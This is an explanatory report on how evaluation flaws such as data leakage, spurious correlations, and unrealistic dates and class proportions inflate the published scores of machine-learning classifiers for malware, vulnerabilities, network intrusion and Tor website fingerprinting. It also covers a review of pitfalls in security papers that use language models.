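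To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets to one and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each feature, using the feature sets of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS.

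| Feature set and measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DREBIN, precision | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| DREBIN, recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS, precision | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| OPSEQS, recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |

With DREBIN's features, the share of malware that the classifier missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%, but accuracy barely changed because ten elevenths of the apps were harmless. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most strongly towards "harmless", so the classifier had partly learned to tell markets apart.

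The drop in recall may not be due to the shortcut alone, because the malware also differed between the datasets. Malicious apps on Google Play have presumably got past Google's own checks and may be harder to recognise. The scores in the right-hand column are probably still too high, because Arp and colleagues deliberately ignored the apps' dates in both tests.

### Vulnerable code

VulDeePecker is a neural network that reads short pieces of source code and flags those with vulnerabilities. Arp and colleagues tested it on 39,757 snippets from its developers' dataset, and 26% of the snippets were labeled vulnerable. The flaws involved buffers, which are fixed-size areas of memory. A program that writes too much into a buffer can let an attacker take control.

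The reviewers first read a random selection of snippets by hand and noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then counted the buffers and found that 115 of the 116 with room for 32 characters were in harmless snippets, as were 96 of the 100 with room for 1,024, although neither size makes code safe.

Arp and colleagues then used layerwise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to score how much each input token, or symbol, contributed. They listed the ten most important tokens for every snippet. A placeholder for a number was on the list for 70.8% of snippets, and the opening bracket for 61.1%, although brackets are common in both safe and vulnerable code. They concluded that VulDeePecker relied on combinations of accidental patterns in the dataset.

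Results from a much simpler classifier supported this conclusion. The classifier, a support vector machine that used only runs of three consecutive tokens, had about one eighteenth as many parameters as VulDeePecker. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. VulDeePecker's network was designed to use the order of tokens across the whole snippet, but a classifier evidently didn't need this ability to score well on the dataset.

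The evidence about what the network learned is indirect. VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders before passing code to the network, so the network can't have used the buffer sizes themselves. Without those sizes, it may be impossible to tell whether the data fit into the buffer. VulDeePecker also cuts each snippet to 50 tokens, which can remove the relevant line. Some labels therefore have no basis in the code the network receives. Arp and colleagues didn't repair the dataset and test again, so this experiment has no corrected score.

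### Programmers and their templates

Researchers can train a classifier to identify who wrote a program from habits such as layout and choice of commands. They often test these classifiers on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming competition, because everyone solves the same problems, which prevents the classifier from succeeding by recognising the problem instead of the author. Arp and colleagues used 1,632 files from the 2017 competition, written by 204 people who each solved eight challenges.

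Competitors work under time pressure, and most pasted a personal template of ready-made code into every file, whether or not they needed it. A classifier can match files by this leftover code without learning how the person writes. Arp and colleagues wrote a tool to remove unused code and applied it to two published attribution methods.

Removing the unused template code from the test files alone reduced the accuracy of both methods by 48%. When Arp and colleagues also removed it from the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6% below the original for one method and 7% for the other. The classifiers had relied on the templates, but they could learn other, more reliable signs of authorship without them. The smaller figures are the better estimate of how far the templates had inflated the scores, because the 48% drop also includes the effect of testing the classifiers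 on files unlike their training data.

### A very conspicuous attack

The fourth experiment used Kitsune, a network intrusion detector built from autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. Autoencoders trained on normal traffic reproduce unusual traffic badly, so Kitsune treats a large error as a sign of attack. It calculates 115 features for each packet.

Kitsune's developers recorded 119 minutes of traffic on a Wi-Fi network with three computers and nine household devices while the Mirai malware spread through it. Arp and colleagues plotted the number of packets in each ten-second interval, and the attack was immediately visible. Harmless traffic also seemed to stop when the attack began after 74 minutes, which suggested that someone had joined separate recordings.

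They therefore tried a detector that only counts packets. It takes the middle half of the counts in normal traffic, extends that range by one and a half times its width on each side, and raises an alarm for any count outside the extended range. It found 99.6% of malicious packets with no false alarms. Kitsune found 87.3% with no false alarms and 88.2% when allowed one per thousand harmless packets.

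This shows that the recording was too easy to demonstrate any benefit from Kitsune's 115 features and set of neural networks. It doesn't prove that Kitsune had learned to count packets, or that counting them would catch Mirai on a real network, where the attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic. Again there is no corrected score, because a fair test would need a different recording.

### Leakage between packets

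A common form of data snooping is leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training data. The clearest measurements of leakage come from recent work on encrypted-traffic classification. This task resembles website fingerprinting, but the classifier usually works outside Tor and can read packet headers as well as timing and size. Many newer classifiers use the design of language models, first learning general patterns from unlabelled traffic and then training on labelled examples of each application or website.

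Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, examined why such models report accuracy of up to 98%. In many studies, researchers had randomly assigned individual packets to the training and test sets, so packets from the same flow, the exchange that makes up a single connection, appeared in both. Of the eight earlier models Zhao and colleagues examined, four had been tested with this kind of split and three with flows kept whole. They could not establish how the data had been divided for the eighth. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) still describes random packet splits as common.

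Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain how a classifier can exploit the overlap. Each end of a connection numbers the data it sends, counting up from a random value, so the leading digits of these sequence numbers stay almost the same throughout a connection but differ between connections. A classifier that has seen one packet from a connection to a website can recognise the others by these digits and label them correctly without knowing anything about the website's traffic in general. Timestamps can also identify a connection, and *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) warns that in some datasets they may identify individual mobile apps.

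Zhao and colleagues retested the models on traffic from 120 websites, keeping every flow entirely in training or entirely in testing. Accuracy barely reached 40%. It dropped below 30% when they also kept fixed what the models had learned from unlabelled traffic, which suggests that this pretraining was of little use. A simple classifier without pretraining matched or outperformed all of them, including a new model that Zhao and colleagues had designed.

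Wickramasinghe and colleagues randomised or removed parts of the packets, retrained the classifiers each time and compared the results across 348 experiments. When they randomised addresses, sequence numbers, timestamps and similar fields, the average accuracy of one well-known model, ET-BERT, fell from 91% to 59%. Another, YaTC, fell from 93% to 68%. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%, so both models had still learned something useful. ET-BERT's accuracy was between 9% and 14% when it received only the encrypted content, so the models had not learned the meaning of that content, contrary to what some earlier researchers had supposed.

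They also found that 98.9% of the sessions in one standard dataset for testing classifiers of encrypted traffic were not encrypted, as were 94.7% of those in another.

### Shared addresses and the cost of removing them

Keeping flows whole doesn't remove all overlap between training and test data, because the same computer may appear in many flows. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised the share of source addresses that occurred in both sets from none to all, and accuracy rose by 32 to 33 percentage points. When they hid addresses and other identifying fields, the same change added only about 8 points.

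They also varied the number of packets taken from each flow. With one packet per flow, a random split gave almost the same result as keeping flows whole, which is expected if packets from the same flow cause the leakage. With all packets included, scores were higher under the random split, by 17.8 points on one dataset and 4.3 points on another.

In a further test, the researchers put all flows started by the same computer in either the training data or the test data, never both. The table shows the F1 score averaged over all classes for two pretrained models and a linear classifier.

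| Dataset and classifier | Flows split at random | Computers kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN, YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% |
| ISCXVPN, NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% |
| ISCXVPN, linear classifier | 50.2% | 18.9% |
| USTC-TFC, YaTC | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| USTC-TFC, NetMamba | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| USTC-TFC, linear classifier | 97.8% | 74.1% |

These drops are upper estimates of how much leakage inflated the scores, because testing a classifier on unfamiliar computers also makes its task harder, especially if the training data came from only a few computers. An operator who will always monitor the same machines might reasonably let the classifier use patterns specific to those machines. Arp and colleagues similarly note, in discussing spurious correlations, that a pattern may be a valid signal for one purpose and an artefact for another.

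Yu and colleagues also warn against judging a feature's importance by removing it only from the test data. When they replaced addresses with zeros in the test set, YaTC's score on USTC-TFC fell from 99.4% to 88.4%. When they zeroed the addresses in the training data too, it returned to 99.5%. YaTC could do without the addresses but had lost points because the test data looked unfamiliar, the same problem as with the programmers' templates. On another dataset, ET-BERT's score fell from 82.4% to 4.3% with addresses zeroed only in the test set, and rose back to just 35.3% with them zeroed in both sets. Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether ET-BERT needed the addresses or had trouble adapting because it had first learned from traffic that contained them.

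### Intrusion detection with whole attacks held out

Published scores overstate how close network intrusion detection is to being solved. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) retested the usual methods on four public datasets. UNSW-NB15 has 2.5 million flow records, CIC-IDS2017 has 2.8 million and CIC-IDS2018 has 16 million. The fourth, CNS-IDS2017, is a version of CIC-IDS2017 that other researchers made by reprocessing the original traffic to correct wrong labels and badly divided flows.

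Leakage arises here even when no flow is divided between the training and test sets. A single attack, such as a program trying thousands of passwords, produces a long series of very similar flows, and a random split puts some in each set. The classifier is then tested on more flows from an attack it has already seen. Features can also leak the answer, so Campos removed internet addresses and several others that might reveal the label or the attacker's software.

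Campos first reproduced the high scores. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached an F1 score of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017 when it only had to separate attacks from harmless traffic, matching an earlier study. Campos then held out one whole attack campaign at a time and trained on the rest. Where the dataset didn't mark campaigns, Campos separated them by recording day. The table shows the best result for each dataset from the eight combinations of method and tree depth that Campos reported, so these figures are slightly optimistic.

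| Dataset | Precision, attack or harmless | Recall, attack or harmless | F1, attack or harmless | F1, naming the attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 80.1% | 47.4% | 0.596 | 0.506 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 87.0% | 68.6% | 0.767 | 0.288 |
| CNS-IDS2017 (corrected) | 98.9% | 91.2% | 0.949 | 0.896 |

On the original 2017 data, the best classifier missed more than half of the attack traffic. When classifying attacks by type, it correctly labelled none of the "infiltration" flows and only 0.5% of the password-guessing flows.

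Not all of the drop from 0.997 to 0.596 can be attributed to leakage. Holding out a campaign can also remove every example of a particular attack tool from training. For example, the 2017 data contain five tools for overwhelming a server with traffic, and Campos treated each as a separate campaign within one class. The test therefore also measured how well a classifier handles unfamiliar tools. Campos had also changed the training by removing some of the harmless traffic and tuning the classifiers' settings.

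With the same strict separation of campaigns, the F1 score on the corrected dataset was 0.949. This is the strongest evidence that leakage alone doesn't explain the poor result on the original dataset. Errors in the original labels and flow records probably explain much of it. The comparison is imperfect because Campos kept only successful attacks in the corrected version, and these may be easier to detect. Still, the result shows that a classifier can do well on whole campaigns it has never seen.

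On UNSW-NB15, with campaigns held out, the random forest's balanced accuracy (average recall across the classes) was 99.3% for separating attacks from harmless traffic but 38.2% for naming the attack type. The main difficulty was rare types, which the classifier often confused with a more common one. Separate detectors for each type did much better, with recall above 95% for all but one. But an operator would have to run them all at once, and Campos didn't test whether their combined alarms would be reliable.

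On CIC-IDS2018, the classifier was relatively good at detecting cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants harmful code in a web page. The evidence of such an attack is in the content of the traffic, but the flow records contain only figures such as packet sizes and timing. So Campos suspects that the classifier learned something about how the dataset's creators simulated the attack, though no experiment has confirmed this.

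### Security papers on language models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) used much the same method to review security research that involves large language models. Three members of the earlier team took part. The review covered all 72 relevant papers the team could find from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, so selection is less of a concern than with the earlier 30 papers. Fifteen researchers, again two to a paper, looked for nine pitfalls, including known ones such as leakage and spurious correlations and others specific to language models.

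Every paper had at least one pitfall. Data leakage affected 47 papers, or 65%, but in 27 of these the reviewers judged it likely and could not confirm it, typically because the test data had been online before the model's developers collected their training data. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, averaging 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the exact percentages are less dependable.

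The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them, but the share varied greatly by type of pitfall. They discussed 60% of the cases in which a language model had supplied labels that nobody checked. Fifty-three papers never said exactly which version of a model they had used, and none mentioned this as a problem. The version can make a large difference. In a test of hate-speech detection, Evertz and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4 caught 82% of hateful posts and another caught 41%.

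To test the effects of leakage, the researchers trained a small model to find vulnerabilities in code and added test examples to its training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion to the amount added. They present this as an illustration and do not claim that published results are inflated by the same amount.

They then looked for real leakage from PrimeVul, a public collection of vulnerable code from software projects. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes on code changes, and asked for the rest. None of the models reproduced any of them, even approximately. Evertz and colleagues had expected to find leakage because the projects are among the most prominent on the web, but after this test they considered it unlikely. A model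 might still have learned from text that it can't repeat.

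## Website fingerprinting when one laboratory condition is changed

Even without leakage, a fingerprinting test can overstate how well an attack works, because the training and test traffic usually come from the same browser and connection, within a few days of each other. A real attacker may not know the victim's browser version or be able to copy the victim's connection. In 2014, Juarez and colleagues changed several of these conditions one at a time to measure their effect on accuracy. In the worst cases, accuracy fell from 67–80% to below 10%.

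### A control crawl and a test crawl

For each condition, the researchers recorded two crawls of the 100 most popular pages. The control crawl used a default setting, and the test crawl was meant to differ only in that setting, such as the browser version. They first trained and tested a classifier on separate parts of the control crawl, which gave the usual laboratory score. They then trained on the control crawl and tested on the test crawl. If nothing else differs, the gap between the two scores is the effect of changing that setting.

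Each classifier trained on 36 visits to every page, and the researchers averaged ten trials with different selections of visits. They tried several classifiers and found similar relative changes, so they mostly reported results for one, called W, which compares sequences of Tor cells. W is a faster but less accurate version of an earlier attack, so its laboratory scores are between 63% and 80%, while others had exceeded 90%.

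Changing one condition at a time gives better evidence of a cause than comparing published scores, because the set of pages, the classifier and the number of visits stay the same. But the size of the effect applies only to that setup. The researchers could not hold everything else fixed, because Tor chooses relays at random and the pages' content changes between crawls. An automated browser made every trace, so the results show how sensitive a classifier is to each condition, not how often it would fail against real people. Juarez and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined in depth what happens when several conditions change together.

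### Older traces, a second tab and another browser

Time had a large effect. The researchers trained W on one crawl and tested it on crawls of the same pages collected up to 90 days later. Accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days. The table shows the results for the other conditions.

| Training traffic | Test traffic | Laboratory score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page at a time | Second page starts 0.5 seconds later | 77.1% | 9.8% |
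| Tor Browser 3.5 | Tor Browser 3.5.2.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Tor Browser 3.5.2.1 | Tor Browser 2.4.7 | 79.6% | 6.5% |
| Leuven | New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Leuven | Singapore | 67.0% | 9.3% |
| Singapore | New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |

The second-tab test used generous scoring, which counted W's answer as correct if it matched either page. Accuracy roughly halved when only the foreground page counted. Starting the second page five seconds later left about 30% of the first page's traffic undisturbed but did not improve accuracy, which was 8.2%, compared with about 2% for guessing.

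A difference in the traces' age or in where they were collected could account for much of the drop in accuracy from 80% to 7% between browser versions 2.4.7 and 3.5.2.1. The paper lists no crawls with version 2.4.7 after 20 February 2014 and none with version 3.5.2.1 before 25 March, so the two sets of traces were at least a month apart, although Juarez and colleagues wrote that they had kept such pairs within five days. The laboratory scores also match those of a crawl in Leuven, Belgium, for the older version and one in New York for the newer, which suggests that the locations differed too. Versions 2.4.7 and 3.5 may allow a fairer comparison, since the list includes a crawl with each from Leuven on the same day. Accuracy between those versions was still only 16% or 30%, depending on which one supplied the training data, but the paper does not say whether these figures come from that pair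 of crawls.

### Why Leuven differed from New York and Singapore

W performed well after the move from Singapore to New York and badly after the move from Leuven, even though Leuven is much closer to New York. Distance therefore can't explain the difference. The computer in Leuven was on a university network, while the other two were in data centres belonging to the same company. Juarez and colleagues attributed the difference to the type of connection, because data centres tend to be closer to the internet's main lines.

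This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it. They had only one computer on a university network and none on a home connection. The Leuven crawl also appears to have used a slightly different browser version from the others, though that difference lowered accuracy by only 4 to 13 percentage points in the browser test. If the connection was responsible, it must have changed more than the speed of the traffic, because W ignores timing and uses only the sequence of cells.

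Newer location tests have found smaller losses. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* reports that Deep Fingerprinting's recall was 92.2% when the training and test traffic came from different networks, compared with 96.8% when both sets mixed traffic from all the networks. Classifiers that relied on timing had larger losses. *ResAware* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary encrypted web traffic without Tor. A classifier with the same design as Deep Fingerprinting had an average F1 score of about 83% in five regions where it had not trained. Waiting 150 days lowered its score more, from 98% to 65%. These studies differ too much from the 2014 experiment in their classifiers and networks to show whether newer classifiers are more robust or the networks were more alike.

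### Other pages on the same website

Juarez and colleagues also took the browsing logs of three of the office volunteers and crawled 100 randomly chosen addresses from each. They tested W on these pages after training it only on the homepages of the 100 most popular sites. W only had to name the right site, but among visits to sites in the popularity ranking, it was correct 15%, 16% and 1% of the time for the three volunteers. The researchers suspected that this was partly because the visits included pages other than homepages.

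Mitseva and Panchenko (2024) tested this directly in *Stop, Don't Click Here Anymore*, using 100 websites and four newer classifiers, each trained on 90 traces per site.

| Training and test pages | CUMUL | k-fingerprinting | Deep Fingerprinting | Var-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same page for both | 82.8% | 88.8% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| One page for training, other pages of the site for testing | 39.2% | 33.1% | 44.1% | 54.0% |
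| Many pages for training, other pages of the site for testing | 56.1% | 63.0% | 70.6% | 76.4% |

A classifier's score on homepages is therefore a poor guide to how well it recognises websites. But more data recovered most of the loss. With about 15 times as many traces, Deep Fingerprinting reached 93.1% and Var-CNN 95.1% on pages they had not seen.

People often read several pages of a site in a row, and combining these visits also made the attack more accurate. In the closed world, it identified the site with almost 90% accuracy from two visits and about 95% from three. In an open world with 5,000 other websites, it reached a perfect F1 score for roughly 60% of the target sites with three visits, but for almost none with one. Tests of isolated page loads can therefore understate how well an attack works as well as overstate it.

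These results depend on the assumption that the attacker can tell where each page load begins and ends, and which visits belong together. Mitseva and Panchenko tested what happened when unrelated pages were mixed in. With five pages from the target site and four from elsewhere, the score of their best method for combining visits fell from 98.3% to 80.8%. Another method, which gave more weight to confident guesses, still reached 97.0%.

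Even a larger crawl may not resemble a person's browsing. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks With Multiagent LLMs* (2025) compared nine classifiers on scripted and human browsing and found that they generalised poorly between the two. It attributes this partly to people visiting different parts of large sites such as Amazon and YouTube, depending on what they want and how far they scroll.

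### Wang and Goldberg's reply

Wang and Goldberg (2016) argued in *On Realistically Attacking Tor with Website Fingerprinting* that an attacker could overcome several of the obstacles found in 2014. They used an open world with 100 monitored pages and a different classifier.

One response to the problem of ageing data is that an attacker needs little of it. With 6,800 training traces, the classifier had 77% recall and a false positive rate of 0.3%. More than doubling the training data raised recall by only about five percentage points. One computer could record 6,800 new traces in less than a day, so the effort of retraining would not deter many attackers.

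They then tested the classifier on the newest traces in their collection. Regular updates helped, as recall was 77% with training data one to three days old and 62% with data not updated for two weeks. But even with the recent data, the false positive rate was 2.3%, nearly eight times as high as when the training traces could come from the same days as the test traces. At that rate, an alarm would multiply the odds of a correct match by about 33 instead of roughly 260. A gap of about a day may therefore have done more harm than is apparent from recall alone.

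The reply was less successful on overlapping pages. When the researchers merged the traffic of two pages, recall was only 15%, so an attacker would have to separate the pages first. This was easy if there was a gap of at least one second without traffic between them. For pages closer together, the researchers counted a split as correct if it was within 25 cells of the true boundary.

| How the pages followed each other | Correct splits |
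|---|---|
| Pause of less than one second | 88% |
| User opened the second page before the first had finished, in the same tab | 63% |
| Both pages loaded at once in different tabs | 32% |

Wang and Goldberg conceded that "we cannot expect to correctly split overlapping pages". Their method suits people who read one page at a time, and earlier studies of browsing without Tor had found that people spend an average of about a minute on each page. Juarez and colleagues had expected Tor users to open several tabs because their connections are slow. Neither team had data on how often Tor users do so, so the practical importance of the second-tab result is uncertain.

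Attempts to filter out background traffic, either an audio stream or a large download, failed. Adding the same background traffic to the training data worked better, with 69% recall during audio streaming and 48% during a download. The false positive rate was about 3% in both cases. Wang and Goldberg said they did not know how accurate the complete attack would be in practice, because that depends on what users do.

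### Eleven attacks under six conditions

Researchers have since designed classifiers for specific obstacles. Early methods for handling several open tabs split the mixed traffic into pieces and classified each piece separately. According to Cui and colleagues, splitting the traffic lost information, and these methods performed poorly with more tabs or heavy overlap. ARES, a newer classifier, instead assigns several websites to one recording. Other classifiers aim to work with few training examples, on unstable networks or before a page has finished loading.

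A classifier that solves one problem may fail at another, so *Beyond a Single Perspective* tested eleven of them under six conditions:

- For defences, it used traffic from 95 websites and applied one of three published defences at random to each trace.
- For change over time, it trained on traffic from March 2024 and tested on traffic from six later dates, up to July 2025.
- For several tabs, it mixed sessions with two to five pages open.
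- For early detection, it cut off each recording after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the loading time.
- For few samples, it gave classifiers trained in March 2024 ten new traces per website from day 270 or day 480.
- For the open world, it used genuine Tor traffic.

The table gives results for seven of the attacks. The figures are accuracy, except for several tabs, where they are precision.

| Attack | Defences | Later dates | Several tabs | 40% of loading time | Ten new traces, day 480 |
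|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 95.8% | 69.1% | 3.4% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| ARES | 95.3% | 66.0% | 64.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| Holmes | 94.6% | 64.6% | 19.4% | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| Var-CNN | 90.1% | 61.9% | 41.1% | 43.2% | 54.1% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 70.4% | 52.5% | 32.6% | 40.7% | 43.2% |
| NetCLR | 64.9% | 54.7% | 15.4% | 40.9% | 23.2% |
| Triplet Fingerprinting | 57.7% | 41.0% | 7.0% | 32.9% | 42.9% |

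No attack did well under every condition. Robust Fingerprinting, designed to withstand defences, was also the most accurate on later dates and with few new traces, but it was no better than guessing with several tabs open. ARES was the best with several tabs but nearly useless early in a page load. Holmes, designed for early detection, was the best at that stage but did poorly with several tabs. Var-CNN had the best result in the open world, with a precision of 50.3% when there were equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits, and 36.3% when there were five unmonitored visits for each monitored one.

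Three of the attacks tested against the defences still exceeded 94% accuracy, so a realistic condition does not defeat every attack. But the benchmark can't be used to measure exactly how much each condition reduced performance, because it uses different datasets for different conditions and has no common baseline test without them. The closest substitute is the test at 80% of the loading time, in which Robust Fingerprinting scored 97.4% and Deep Fingerprinting 92.9%. Both scored between 28 and 41 percentage points lower on later dates.

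In the 2014 experiment, W was trained on single pages and tested on overlapping ones, whereas the classifiers in the benchmark's several-tabs test were both trained and tested on overlapping pages. Their low scores reflect the difficulty of the task as well as any limits of the classifiers, and the ARES results show that suitable training and design can recover much of the loss.

Some failures may come from the way the benchmark trained the attacks. NetCLR averaged 54.7% on later dates without retraining but only about 22% on day 270 after receiving ten new traces per website, so the new traces seem to have made it worse. Robust Fingerprinting's chance-level result with several tabs is also suspicious, since the older Deep Fingerprinting did much better. The benchmark paper is also inconsistent about ARES, reporting weak open-world performance in its results section but describing it as better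 than expected in its discussion.

Most of the tests still change only one condition, although real browsing can combine several. The ARES dataset varies both the browser version and the number of open tabs. *DEMUX* (2026), which proposes another multi-tab classifier, uses that dataset. However, its tests of defences use two-tab traffic made by combining recordings of single pages, because existing defences were designed for one page at a time.

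### False positives that closed-world accuracy missed

A change of location can badly weaken a classifier while barely lowering its closed-world score. Walsh and colleagues found this using traffic from the same 60 streaming videos, recorded at ten data centres around the world. They trained a classifier on traffic from each location and tested it on traffic from all ten. On ordinary encrypted connections, closed-world accuracy stayed above 99% for every pair of training and test locations.

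They then added 64,000 unmonitored videos, all recorded at a data centre in the western United States, and compared false positive rates at 50% recall. Classifiers trained at seven of the nine other locations had more than twice as many false positives as the one trained there. Two of them had about twenty times as many, and one trained in South Africa had about fifty times as many.

In the closed world, a classifier only has to pick the closest of the 60 videos, so it can be right even when the match is poor. An open-world alarm also requires the match to be close enough. If a different connection makes genuine matches weaker, the attacker has to accept weaker matches to keep recall at 50%, and more unmonitored videos trigger false alarms. This would explain the result, although Walsh and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

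Over Tor, the closed-world test did show a drop in accuracy, by as much as 30% between some locations. False positives rose 18-fold and 25-fold for two Asian locations but changed little for the other seven. The location with the 25-fold increase had shown no increase on ordinary connections. The researchers found no good explanation for which locations did badly.

These results complicate the explanation for the Leuven drop. All ten computers were in Amazon data centres, so sharing a company and a type of connection does not guarantee that a classifier will transfer well. Video may be more sensitive than web pages to a change in the connection, because a player can respond by switching picture quality. The exact multiples are also uncertain, because one location had a factor of 0.0, which suggests that some comparisons involved very few false positives. The classifiers in this test also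 had no unmonitored videos in their training data, so stronger ones might lose more or less.

Shortening the recordings had a similar effect on ordinary connections. When Walsh and colleagues cut the recordings from four minutes to 30 seconds, closed-world accuracy was still 98%, but the false positive rate was about ten times as high. The closed-world error rate rose with the false positive rate (the correlation was 0.992), but only by a point or two, which a reader could easily dismiss.

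## Malware classifiers re-tested with realistic dates and proportions

The dates of the apps and the share of them that are malicious matter especially in tests of malware classifiers. In the best-known experiment on these conditions, the F1 score of Drebin, an Android malware classifier, fell from 0.98 to 0.47 once both were realistic. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, first ran the experiment on three years of apps. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended *TESSERACT*, repeated it on five years of apps. Both teams call an unrealistic share of malware "spatial bias", and using dates in a way that could not occur in practice "temporal bias".

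### Apps and labels from the future

Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues had already raised the problem of dates in *Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection for Android Applications* (2014). Researchers usually tested with ten-fold cross-validation, which ignores dates. Allix and colleagues gathered about 200,000 Android apps and dated each by when its developer had packaged the code, so they could choose training apps older than the test apps. Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues concluded in *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?* (2015) that training on a random selection of known malware "yields significantly biased results".

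The labels used to train a classifier have dates too. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) studied 1.1 million programs submitted between January 2012 and June 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus engines on each file. They compared three ways of testing the same kind of classifier. In the two that kept the programs in chronological order, they retrained the classifier every week and tested it on the following week's programs.

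| Programs used in training | Labels used in training | Malware detected at a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| From any date (cross-validation) | Final | 92% |
| Older than the test programs | Final | 91% |
| Older than the test programs | Those available at the time | 72% |

Antivirus engines often miss new malware at first. Among programs that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% had gained at least five detections by the last scan, while only 0.25% had lost as many. A classifier trained on the final labels therefore benefits from detections that the engines had not yet made when the programs first appeared.

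Part of the 19-point gap may come from old scans, because VirusTotal rescanned a program only when someone submitted it again. Miller and colleagues estimated how much detection could improve if labels were updated sooner. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier detected 76% of malware with the labels available at the time. It would have detected 80% if every correct label had arrived within four weeks, and 84% if every one had arrived within one week. These are upper limits, since some malware stays unrecognised for longer, and both are well below the 92% detected with final labels.

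Putting the programs in date order lowered detection by only one point in this experiment. The effect was far larger in *TESSERACT*, mainly because the classifiers there went much longer without new training data.

### Five years of Android apps

Kan and colleagues took 259,230 apps from AndroZoo, dated from January 2014 to December 2018. About 10% of them (26,387) were malicious, and the monthly share stayed between 8% and 12%. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it, and as harmless if none did. In the realistic test, they trained a classifier on the 2014 apps and tested it on the apps from the next four years without updating it.

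They tested two classifiers, Drebin and DeepDrebin. Drebin is a linear support vector machine trained on static features, which Arp and colleagues also used in their Android experiment. DeepDrebin gives the same features to a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units each.

The table shows F1 scores for malware. The percentages in the headings are the share of malware in both training and test.

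| How the researchers chose the apps | Drebin, 10% | Drebin, 90% | DeepDrebin, 10% | DeepDrebin, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Test includes apps older than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Training on 2014, test on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

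Two of these values look doubtful. Drebin's 0.49 in the second row is much lower than DeepDrebin's 0.92 and the 0.93 that Pendlebury and colleagues reported for Drebin in the same setting on the smaller dataset. DeepDrebin's 0.36 in the last row is lower than the value of about 0.45 implied by the number of errors Kan and colleagues list elsewhere for this test.

### Relatives in the training data

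Changing the share of malware lowers Drebin's score from 0.98 to 0.85, and changing the dates lowers it further, to 0.47. Malware families are a large part of the reason for the second drop.

Members of a malware family share code and behaviour, so a classifier trained on one can often recognise the others. Ten-fold cross-validation scatters each family across the ten parts of the dataset. If a malicious app has only two relatives in the data, there is about a 99% chance that at least one is in the training set when the app is tested. Once the classifier is deployed, apps from a new family have no relatives in the training data.

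In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) used a dataset with the same size, period and source as the extended *TESSERACT* data. They trained on the 2014 data and calculated what share of the malware in each later month belonged to families already in the training set. The share fell steadily as new families replaced old ones.

Even so, the drop from 0.85 to 0.47 overstates the effect of date order alone. In cross-validation, Drebin trained on about 233,000 apps from all five years, but in the realistic test it trained on only about 58,000, all from 2014. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin each month on all past apps, its F1 score averaged about 0.79 over the four years, so most of the loss came from leaving the classifier unchanged. That fits the one-point effect that Miller and colleagues found when they retrained every week. The 0.79 is probably too high, because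 it relied on final antivirus labels.

### Too few harmless apps

A test set with too much malware raises precision even if the classifier is no better. In the realistic test, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. It detected roughly 36% of the malware, and about 70% of its alarms were correct.

If a researcher now deletes harmless apps at random until malware makes up 90% of the test, recall stays at 36% because the malicious apps haven't changed. But only about 40 of the false alarms remain, so precision rises above 99%. Kan and colleagues report that this raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.53. The low recall prevented it from rising much further.

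The larger increases in the table also depend on the training data. Training on 90% malware makes a classifier more likely to flag apps, which raises recall but also causes more false alarms. If the test contains few harmless apps, those false alarms barely affect the score. Under cross-validation, Drebin trained on 90% malware scored 0.98 when the test was also 90% malware, but only 0.55 when the test was 10% malware.

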